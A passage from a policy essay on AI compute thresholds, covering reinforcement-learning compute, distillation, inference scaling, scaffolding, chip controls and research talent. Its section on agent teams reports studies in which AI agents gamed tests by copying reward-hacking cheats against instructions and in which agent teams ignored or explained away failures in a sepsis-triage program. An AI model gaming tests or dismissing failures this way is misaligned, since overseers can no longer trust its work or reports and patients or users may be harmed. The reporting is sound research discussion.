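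Epoch's other example is R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning. Epoch puts the compute for this at a fifth of that used in pre-training, which looks much too high. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the run used 512 H800 chips for about 198 hours. At the chip's rated speed of about 10^15 operations a second, that would be 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or around a tenth of pre-training, and chips never reach their rated speed. Epoch assumes elsewhere that reinforcement learning achieves 5 to 20 percent of that speed, which would put the run at roughly 2 to 7 × 10^22 FLOP, at most about 2 percent of the model's total. The correction strengthens Epoch's argument, since DeepSeek got the same improvement with less compute.

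The improvement is uneven. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch examined showed none, and reasoning models gained little at writing fiction or at guessing where someone took a photograph. They gained most on tasks where a computer can check the answer. A computer can also easily check whether a program breaks into a server, so hacking is a natural candidate for the same kind of training.

### How much compute reinforcement learning takes now

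A share of 2 percent is already out of date. Epoch's 2025 article estimated that developers were increasing compute for reasoning training tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- or fivefold a year. The growth in reasoning training has to slow once reinforcement learning takes up much of the total. Few companies publish the split, and the evidence from 2026 is fragmentary.

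Cursor, which makes programming software, built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor reports that 85 percent of the total compute, including what Moonshot had used, went into its own additional training and reinforcement learning. The share is probably lower at companies that do their own pre-training, since Composer 2.5 is a specialised model built on another company's base. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20 percent for a model of 50 million parameters to 28 percent for one of 680 million. These models are tiny, so the direction of the trend is more informative than the percentages.

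Counting operations also understates reinforcement learning's share of chip time. Epoch assumes that pre-training achieves 15 to 35 percent of a chip's rated speed, roughly double the rate for reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning runs at half the efficiency of pre-training and accounts for a fifth of the operations, it takes a third of the chip time.

OpenAI improved its models a great deal through post-training alone. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an industry newsletter, write that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o. According to a September 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Ranking the two by training compute would therefore have wrongly put GPT-4.5 ahead.

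Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expected this kind of shift to undermine laws based on scale. Writing in January 2025, amid reports that larger pre-training runs were disappointing their makers, he warned that so many more companies might reach the frontier by other routes that a regulator could not follow them all. He was right that reasoning would drive the next advances. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that the best score on its index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But the same page shows that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The leading developers added reinforcement learning while continuing to scale up. Cursor is following them and is now training a much larger model from scratch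 with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute.

Researchers also disagree about whether reasoning training will keep its advantage. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, compared the curves that OpenAI published for o1 and concluded that a developer would need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match what 100 times more inference compute achieves. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that he read the slopes off a few points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis, and that better algorithms have since made the training more efficient. Nobody outside the companies has the data to settle this. If Ord is right, the first operations of reasoning training improved models more than later ones do, and a simple total of operations becomes less misleading as developers do more of this training.

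### The pace of algorithmic progress

Better methods also affect pre-training, through new designs and cleaner data. Researchers usually express the pace of progress as the factor by which the compute needed for a given level of performance falls each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three well-known estimates, including one from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and in all three the compute needed halves every six to eight months.

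The agreement is less solid than it appears. One of the three estimates, about threefold a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is based on the falling price of running models, not on the compute used to train them. A much higher estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. It looks only at models that reached an existing level of capability with less training compute than any before them, and concludes that the compute needed to reach a given level halves every two months. A higher figure is to be expected because catching up is easier than leading, and it is arguably the figure that matters for models below a threshold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of tenfold a year once post-training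 is included, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

The 10^26 FLOP threshold dates from October 2023. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a developer in October 2026 could match the performance that needed 10^26 FLOP in 2023 with only 3.7 × 10^24, which is also below the European threshold of 10^25. At tenfold a year, the developer would need 10^23 FLOP, less than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, though this figure compounds a guess over three years and shouldn't be taken literally.

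Two findings make this less of a concern. Epoch AI attributes much of the progress to better data, including text written by stronger models, which newcomers can't get without access to those models. Some of the gains also appear only at scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Epoch AI discusses, found that the Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in runs of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Such improvements favour the developers with the most chips, who are already over the threshold.

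Heim and Koessler point out that if regulators lower the threshold to keep pace, more start-ups and university groups will be able to afford to cross it, and regulators will have to supervise more of them.

### Whose compute counts in distillation?

Soon after training R1, DeepSeek used its answers to fine-tune several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results. On the AIME mathematics competition R1 scored 79.8 percent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. Epoch notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough for this kind of transfer, which allows a rough bill for the larger student:

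- One pass through the data by the student: 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP
- Writing the data, with 37 billion of R1's parameters active for each token: 2 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9) ≈ 3 × 10^20 FLOP
- Training the teacher, on Epoch's estimate: 4 × 10^24 FLOP

If a law counts only the compute used to train the student, the new ability adds almost nothing to the total. Including the compute used to generate the data, as the EU does for synthetic data, hardly changes this. Including the teacher's training raises the total enormously, but it adds the same 4 × 10^24 operations to the student that scored 28.9 percent as to the one that scored 72.6 percent. A small e-mail sorter trained on a frontier model's answers would itself count as a frontier model. The student's developer often couldn't calculate the total, because companies such as OpenAI don't publish how much compute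 they used to train the teacher.

A single compute total can't capture both the teacher's compute, which limits what there is to learn, and the student's size and data, which determine how much of it the student learns. New York's original distillation clause avoided this problem by using the teacher's status and the cost of the distillation as its criteria. But the clause would have covered only very large-scale distillation. At the chip price that Heim and Koessler assume, its $5 million minimum pays for about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, while the student's training described above would cost around $540.

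Governments now argue about distillation too. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Anthropic had earlier made the same accusation against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. One unnamed official told Reuters that Washington regards the practice as the main reason China is closing the gap, but two people who know the Chinese developers said it was one cause among several (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November 2026).

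Epoch's analysis, which predates the advisory, is consistent with both views. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, 25 times what the transfer from R1 required. It thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold, which was roughly the gap in resources between the leading American companies and their poorer rivals. Models trained by distillation also tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, and they still need their own reinforcement learning. Yet Epoch finds distillation the most convincing of the explanations it considers, because new algorithms and borrowed ideas help rich laboratories as much as poor ones. Distillation could well be the largest single cause even if the Chinese companies did most of the work themselves.

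### Should the count stop at pre-training?

Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 for leaving post-training out of the compute count altogether, for three reasons. First, scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, so there isn't the same evidence for using a combined total. Second, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14 percent. Third, many people fine-tune the same model many times, and requiring each of them to measure and report compute again would be a great burden for little benefit.

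The argument that post-training uses too small a share of compute to matter no longer holds. A rule that counted only pre-training would record about 15 percent of the compute behind Composer 2.5. The argument that there is too little evidence on how post-training scales has also weakened, because researchers have begun to fit scaling laws that cover pre-training and reinforcement learning together, though so far only for small models.

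The practical argument still holds for the thousands of outsiders who adapt a model cheaply, but it is weak for a developer's own reinforcement learning, which the developer plans, pays for and logs like any other large run. *Thomson* (2026) shows that this compute can be counted. Its developers followed the EU guidelines and reported 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for their larger model, including the work of 32 chips used only to run a model that marked answers. Epoch had complained that the rules leave out such marking, but at least one developer reads them as including it. Counting a developer's own post-training, as the state laws do, therefore seems better than stopping at pre-training.

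This accounts for post-training that uses a lot of compute, which shows up in the total, but not for effective methods that use little. For these, Heim and Koessler suggest setting the threshold with the improved model in mind, and perhaps ten times lower as a safety margin. They doubted that post-training could make up for orders of magnitude of pre-training. GPT-5 is consistent with their view, since the larger predecessor it overtook was not a hundred times its size. But a tenfold margin covers only one gain like o1's. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the margin lasts about two years, and at tenfold a year it lasts one. California, New York and Illinois adopted the 2023 figure without any margin.

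## Inference compute and scaffolding

Even post-training that uses little compute adds slightly to the operation count, C. But C stops growing when training ends, so it is the same whether a model runs for a second or a week on a problem. Users can still get much better results by running the model for longer, or by surrounding it with software that lets it execute code, look things up or share work among several copies.

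### Three ways to spend more on a finished model

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token takes about 2 × N operations, where N is the number of parameters. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, add a term that grows with the length of the text, but the parameter term is usually much larger. For Llama 3.1 405B, the parameter term is about 8.1 × 10^11 operations per token. At that rate, the model would have to write about 47 trillion tokens before inference used as much compute as training. No single user comes near that, but a popular service can, and Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that inference for leading models often takes far more compute than training.

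The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. Each token it generates is added to its input for the next one, so it can keep intermediate results, detect a mistake and start again. Accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the compute, so if going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 adds ten points to a score, adding another ten takes 100,000 tokens in total.

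A user can also have the model make many attempts and then pick one. Suppose it solves a certain problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1 percent chance of answering correctly on each attempt, 100 independent attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one right answer, and 1,000 make it nearly certain. Attempts by the same model aren't really independent, though, because it tends to repeat its errors, and if it has no chance of answering correctly, more attempts don't help. Someone also has to find the few right answers among about 990 wrong ones. Computer programs can be checked by running tests, and formal proofs by proof-checking software. Without a checker, the usual method is to take the most common answer, but an answer that appears once in a hundred attempts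 will usually be outnumbered by a more common mistake.

Running many copies of a model at once on different work increases the amount of work done but doesn't improve any single answer. Epoch AI points out that twice as many copies produce twice the output. This matters for harms that depend on volume, such as fraud by personal message or searching thousands of company networks for weak points.

### How much training can running time replace?

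In 2023 Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson estimated how far inference compute can replace training compute. They studied five techniques, including longer reasoning, repeated attempts and trimming a trained model to make it smaller. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their rule of thumb that each technique can reduce either kind of compute by about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) by increasing the other by somewhat more than one order of magnitude. Toby Ord writes in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that ten times more inference improves performance about as much as three to ten times more pre-training.

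Inference compute can replace training compute only up to a point. Villalobos and Atkinson thought that combining techniques could save only two or three orders of magnitude of training compute, because many techniques work in the same way and their savings can't simply be added together. They found a wider range for tasks where a computer can easily check answers and wrong answers do no harm. On those tasks, a million times more inference compute might replace a thousand times more training compute. They expected few economically important tasks to qualify, but named hacking as a possible exception.

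During a fellowship at MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the rule on newer models in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. MIRI has proposed a treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, so its proposal depends on how much inference compute could improve a model trained just below that limit. On GPQA Diamond, the science test on which o1 made its large gain, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens across the whole test to score 70 percent, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300.

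1,600,000 ÷ 111,300 ≈ 14.4, and log₁₀(14.4) ≈ 1.16

Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. In the appendix, the 1.4 comes from the same comparison of token counts, so it looks like a mistake, perhaps from confusing a factor of 14 with its logarithm. The correct figure is about 1.2. Both figures fall within the range that Villalobos and Atkinson gave.

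Counting tokens also overstates the extra inference compute needed. A model trained with a tenth of the compute is usually smaller, so it uses less compute per token. If parameters grow with the square root of training compute, the smaller model has about a third as many, and generating 14 times as many tokens takes only about 4.5 times as many operations. Inference compute would then substitute for training compute at a better rate than the rule of thumb suggests. The comparison is rough, though, because it uses the top-scoring models in each group, which were released at different times and had different post-training, and the training compute for many of them is an outside estimate.

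Two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, allow a tighter comparison. The larger took about nine times as much training compute, and users can set how much each one reasons. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, its score rose five times as fast with extra reasoning as the smaller model's did. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that deal with customers, the smaller model gained more from extra reasoning. Ruiloba Portilla suspects that large models get more out of extra tokens on hard tasks and small models on easy ones. If so, extra reasoning is a poor substitute for training on the hard tasks that worry regulators most. But two models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule.

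The same analysis finds that, for models released in each half-year it covers, scores eventually level off as the models use more tokens. Newer models can generally use more tokens before that happens, and the cost of reaching a given score has fallen fast. Ruiloba Portilla puts the median fall at 73-fold a year on a widely used index of benchmarks, and at 27-fold by a different method that leaves out an outlier. At those rates, a performance that costs a hundred times too much today would become affordable in 13 to 17 months. The evidence for a plateau comes from single runs of each benchmark, so it doesn't cover repeated attempts with a checker, where Villalobos and Atkinson found the longest span.

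### What Ord concludes for policy

Ord warned in his essay that a shift to inference could "derail the current paradigm of AI governance via training compute thresholds". He revised the essay as *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), a technical report published by GovAI, a research centre on AI policy. There he says instead that the shift "complicates" the use of thresholds. His main example in both versions is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, far below every legal threshold, that might perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP by using 10,000 times more inference.

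The calculation trades four orders of magnitude of inference compute for three of training compute, which is consistent with the exchange rate. It also requires the full range that Villalobos and Atkinson thought possible, which is why Ruiloba Portilla doubts it. Ord concedes that current methods often reach a plateau, but he points out that developers keep increasing the amount of compute models can use before they reach it. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

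He does not want to abandon thresholds. Large models benefit from extra inference too, so the most capable systems will probably still be ones trained with a lot of compute. This is a good argument for using a threshold to find the leading models, but a weaker one for leaving alone every model below it, since what those models can do depends on how much someone is willing to pay for inference.

Some other consequences reduce risk. If a developer reaches a new level of ability by using 100 times more inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, so they affect the world more slowly. A stolen or openly released model becomes less valuable to anyone who wants to run it for millions of customers, because they still have to pay the running costs. But a thief who wants help with one attack, or with one step towards a biological weapon, needs only a few good answers. Ord notes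 that inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough for that person.

He considers several fixes. Regulators could require developers to test models with realistic amounts of inference, as the EU's code of practice already does. They could also keep the 10^26 threshold and add a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models with post-training that lets them use a lot of inference. When he wrote, only some models had this kind of post-training. Reasoning training is now so common that the rule would be close to a plain 10^24 threshold, which would cover gpt-oss-120b at about 4.9 × 10^24. He also considers triggers based on tested capability, which the EU Act allows but California's law doesn't. In an earlier essay, he rejected the most obvious fix, adding inference to the total, because a threshold is supposed to identify dangerous models and this one would depend on how each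 person used them.

Inference can also feed back into training. A developer can let a model reason at great length, train a new version to give the same answers without the reasoning, and then repeat the cycle with the improved model. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way in 2017. It played 25,000 games a round using a search through possible moves, then trained its network to predict the search's choices. After 40 days it was far stronger than any human player. In late 2025 Ord had seen no company do the same with language models, and he listed several reasons it might fail. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are now in place, since developers favour smaller models and running them keeps getting cheaper, but public data can't show whether anyone is doing it.

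The EU's count would capture this loop because it includes the computation used to generate synthetic data. But a company could go through several cycles before it puts a model on the market, which is when most of its EU duties begin. Ord therefore wants companies to disclose what their current systems can do and their near-term plans for improving them. The confidential summaries on internal use that California now requires partly meet this goal.

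### What counts as scaffolding

Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents to work with. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, describe each agent in their experiments by its model, its role, its tools, the other agents it can contact, and the tasks it starts with. Everything after the model on that list is scaffolding, and so is the program that runs the agents, often called a harness. In their system it works roughly like this:

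1. The harness gives the model its instructions and a task, or a message from another agent.
2. The model writes a reply, which may include a request to use a tool, for example to run a program or edit a file.
3. The harness carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next.
4. The cycle repeats until the model replies without a request. The agent then waits for a new task or message.

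Scaffolding differs from post-training in that it leaves the model's parameters unchanged. It usually uses more inference compute, but it is distinct from the amount of compute used. A company can use a million tokens on one long line of reasoning, a hundred separate attempts or a team of nine agents, and get three different results from about the same number of operations. In practice, developers often use reinforcement learning to teach a model to work with particular tools, so part of an increase in score comes from training rather than scaffolding.

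AlphaGo Zero shows how much software can add to a fixed model. The finished network had a rating of 3,055 when it chose moves without any search, about the level of a professional, and 5,185 with its search software. Under the usual rating formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the network with search. Go suits this kind of search unusually well because the rules are fixed and every game has a clear result.

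Teams of language-model agents can also gain skill. Srinivasan and colleagues cite 2024 research in which such teams exploited previously unknown flaws in real software substantially more often than single agents did. Their own experiments, published in November 2026, measure how working in teams affects safety.

### Teams that behave worse than their members

Srinivasan and colleagues gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of nine agents running the same model. The job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. They asked for a program that would catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000.

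Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, but the budget of $1,000 per patient was enough to treat only 14. A program that stayed within the budget would miss at least half the cases. The researchers wanted to see whether the program would exceed the budget or miss cases. In the team, a project manager divided the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers, who had no direct contact with one another. The researchers ran most versions about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

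| Model | Change in share of sepsis cases caught, team against single agent |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 percentage points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −35 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About −1 |

The most capable model did worst on this task but had the smallest gap of the five on another. Good results from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, therefore don't predict how a team will behave on a given task.

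Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. An agent working alone builds the whole program and sees which patients the program misses, while a programmer in a team may never run the finished version. Agents in teams checked for such failures less often, and when they found one they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Users often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, so a team can fail in this way without any single agent behaving strangely.

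Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and a group chat helped only some of the models. The reliable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with one programmer who had the authority to fix any part of the system. The study treats the single agent's choice as the right one, and a hospital short of money might disagree. But the team's choice changed by up to 59 points with no change to the model.

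In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether agents learn to cheat from one another. In 17 experiments, about 20,000 agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty and correct code failed it. An agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the faulty test, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. In the first experiment, 7 percent of the agents that worked alone, all running an OpenAI model, broke this rule.

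Vaid then put agents running the same model in teams that shared a record of each member's earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34 percent) still went on to cheat.

The wording of the scaffold also mattered. In the first round, when the record was empty, a third of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the agents' instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

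In larger networks, 256 agents each saw the work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one persistent cheater. By the fourth round after the first cheat, 30 percent of the agents were cheating. Agents with a cheating neighbour broke the rule 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent for agents without one. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of agents cheating fell from 30 percent to 12 percent. On a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

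Vaid favors the explanation that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. The cheat may instead show them how to pass a test they couldn't otherwise pass, which fits better with the fact that they also copied rejected cheats. Both explanations are probably partly right, since agents copied much less when only the label changed from accepted to rejected. The experiments used one kind of task, and most began with a cheat Vaid had planted. Models also differ. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model.

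The state laws don't specify whether a developer should test one copy of a model or 256. Even if a developer tests teams of copies, its customers can arrange the copies in ways it didn't test.

### An agent built on another company's model

A start-up with 20 employees could rent access to a frontier model, write software that runs several hundred copies of it as a team to break into computer networks, and sell the service to companies that want to test their defences. Because the start-up would have trained nothing, it would have no duties as a frontier developer in California, New York or Illinois, whatever its revenue. The EU's one-third test for modified models wouldn't apply to it either.

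A rule can instead apply to the developer of the underlying model. California's definition of catastrophic risk can include harm from such combinations, so a large developer has to consider them before release. The start-up's software may not exist yet, so the developer can only test with the best scaffolding it has and leave a safety margin for better scaffolding that others will invent. After release, it can monitor how the start-up uses the model and cut off access. This approach makes a single company accountable, though that company did not design the agent.

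This fails when the start-up uses models from several developers. Srinivasan and colleagues cite work from 2025 showing that an adversary can combine individually safe models to complete harmful tasks that none of them could reliably do alone. Each developer sees only its own share of the requests and may have tested its model properly.

If the start-up downloads an open-weight model, the developer can't monitor how it is used or cut off access. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked backwards from security fixes that had not yet reached users. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. On that measure, a provider's ability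 to refuse service delays a determined start-up by about half a year.

### A user who buys a thousand times more

Now take a customer with no special software, who normally uses 10,000 tokens on a hard problem and decides to pay for 10 million. On a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that takes

(8.1 × 10^11) × 10^7 ≈ 8 × 10^18 FLOP

Based on Heim and Koessler's figure for the A100, one chip would take about seven hours to do this much computation at its rated speed, or a few days at more realistic speeds. The model is too large to fit on one chip, but the total computation is still tiny. A law requiring cloud companies to report customers who use more than this amount would cover nearly all customers.

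At the rate Ord gives, using a thousand times more inference compute would improve performance as much as using about 30 to 1,000 times more training compute, if the gains don't plateau. For tasks whose answers are easy to check, Villalobos and Atkinson's figures imply about 30 times. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP might then handle that one problem as well as a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is well over the American threshold. The state laws would cover neither the model nor the user.

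If the model is over the threshold, its developer can test it with the customer's token budget first. Giving 1,000 test problems that budget of 10 million tokens each would take about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.02 percent of what Meta used to train Llama. Requiring tests with very large budgets would therefore be a small burden on companies that already have to test, and the requirement would apply before release, when the developer can still add safeguards. Testing can't cover every case, since a user with a single goal can always use more tokens on it than a developer uses on each of a thousand problems. A company that sells access can also see unusual spending as it happens. Neither check exists for an open-weight model below the threshold that runs on the user's own chips.

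### Inference also needs chips

Defenders of compute governance can reply that inference and scaffolding still depend on hardware. A training threshold may miss the customer who uses 10 million tokens, but anyone who wants to run millions of agents needs an enormous number of chips, and the case for controlling training chips applies equally to them.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate from projected memory shipments that chips produced from 2025 through 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's best models. Running day and night, these agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chips could run about 1.9 billion agents at once. Construction delays could hold back some of this capacity, and hours worked don't measure the quality of the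 work.

The compute needed to run models is also scarce, which makes control of chips more effective. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Most of the hardware is in places where American law applies. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 percent of global AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10 percent to China. A country with a tenth of the chips can still run a stolen or downloaded model, but it can't run as many copies.

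Ord is less confident, because training works best with its chips in one place, while inference can be spread over many smaller data centres, which makes customer checks, site monitoring and export controls less effective. Ownership is also spread out. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Epoch AI thinks the rest probably includes smaller developers, people running open-weight models and non-language systems. Chips also get past export controls. Epoch AI finds trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia.

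Chip controls still work despite these objections, though less well. Smuggling on that scale is expensive, and a company that runs a hundred million agents can't hide its electricity use. The controls can limit how many agents an organisation runs before those agents exist, but they can't stop one person from using a few chips for a few days to carry out a single attack.

Limits on inference also need the right unit. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines data on chip sales with an index of how well the chips run models. In its estimate, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The remaining factor of about 1.8 reflects improvements that operations per second don't measure. A limit that counted only operations would repeat the mistake that Buchanan regretted in the 2022 export controls.

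## Skilled people, research organisations and AI that does research

The triad does not list the researchers and engineers who devise training methods and scaffolding as a separate input. This omission was easier to defend when only people did AI research. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI were working several times as many hours as the staff, so research labour now depends partly on chips.

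### Is talent a fourth input?

On one view, people matter only through the algorithms and data they produce. Once a researcher has written down a better training method, anyone with the code and enough chips can use it, even if the researcher leaves. A regulator assessing how dangerous a finished model is can ignore who built it, because whatever the builders' skill contributed is already in its parameters.

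The opposing view is that much of the skill is what sociologists call tacit knowledge, which never gets written down. An engineer who has watched several large training runs fail may notice early that another is going wrong, and an experienced researcher has a sense of which of fifty possible experiments are worth running on the available chips. The sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser in the early 1970s, and none of them got one working from written sources alone.

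Frontier AI research seems similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes a long chain of work in which researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch the bugs and fit it into a core training run. A failure at any point can hold up everything else. A rival that hires the researcher who designed the improvement gets only one part of this chain.

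The two views apply to different questions. Models with identical parameters carry the same risk whoever trained them, so a rule for classifying finished models does not need to include talent. But talent is a separate input when predicting who will build the next leading model, or how much a company will get out of its chips. Leaving it out is therefore a bigger problem for export controls and industrial policy than for compute thresholds.

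### Where leading researchers train and work

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) pointed out that when DeepSeek released R1, public debate focused more on the company's data and computing power than on its people. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Johnston and Zegart collected the affiliations and citation counts of everyone listed on DeepSeek's first five major papers. The Hoover Institution published their update in June 2026, which adds two more papers.

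| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Share whose recorded careers are entirely in China | 55.2% | 53.5% |
| Median citations, all authors | 249 | 681 |
| Median citations, 31 authors on every paper | About 700 | About 1,200 |

The 2026 share covers only the 271 authors with known affiliations, which leaves out almost a quarter of the total. DeepSeek's fame also partly explains the rise in citations. Even so, DeepSeek has built models close to the frontier, and more than half of its known researchers never trained at a foreign institution. Restricting American visas or university places would not have stopped those people.

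Johnston and Zegart also conclude that the United States has a problem keeping the researchers it trains. The 80 authors with an American affiliation are the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most of them are now in China. Of all the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up there. But the sample includes only people who wrote papers for DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It largely misses Chinese researchers who stayed in the United States, so it was bound to contain mostly people who went home.

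Studies that start from researchers in general give a different picture. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China's economy, looked at researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022. Among the top fifth, 47 percent had taken their first degree in China, but only 28 percent worked there, compared with 42 percent in the United States. The Carnegie Endowment later followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. The United States seems to have kept most of the researchers it attracted, while China trained enough to staff a leading laboratory anyway.

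### What governments can do about people

Governments have less control over people than over chips, and some of the measures they use work against each other. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new petitions to employ workers from abroad on the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled employees. Since early 2026 the lottery for these visas has favoured better-paid applicants. Frontier laboratories can afford the fee, and the salaries they offer improve their applicants' chances in the lottery. At a university, the fee can exceed a junior researcher's annual pay.

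The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. America's 2022 chip controls also require Americans to get a licence before helping to make advanced chips in China, but that rule does not cover work on AI models. California does not enforce most contracts that bar an employee from joining a competitor, so engineers there can move freely between rival laboratories and take what they know with them.

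Governments also need these people. Biden's 2023 executive order included a recruitment drive for AI specialists, which lost its legal basis when Trump revoked the order. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced the US Tech Force, which aims to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year terms, mainly to modernise government systems rather than supervise AI companies.

This shortage limits every other rule. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates the work involved in checking one question at one company. METR is a non-profit in California that tests frontier models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not reach a unanimous view, even with Anthropic's researchers available to explain the figures.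 A state office that receives confidential risk summaries every three months needs staff who can tell a good one from a bad one.

The tools are expensive as well. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Over 250 working days that comes to more than $150,000, roughly the salary of a senior specialist in the US government. A regulator that wanted to work the way the companies do would have to pay for both the specialists and their tools.

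A trigger based on measured capability might select the right models more often than one based on a count of operations, but only if the regulator had people who could judge the measurements. Checking a count of operations takes far less skill.

### A simple model of research

Economists describe research with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses one from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

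software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

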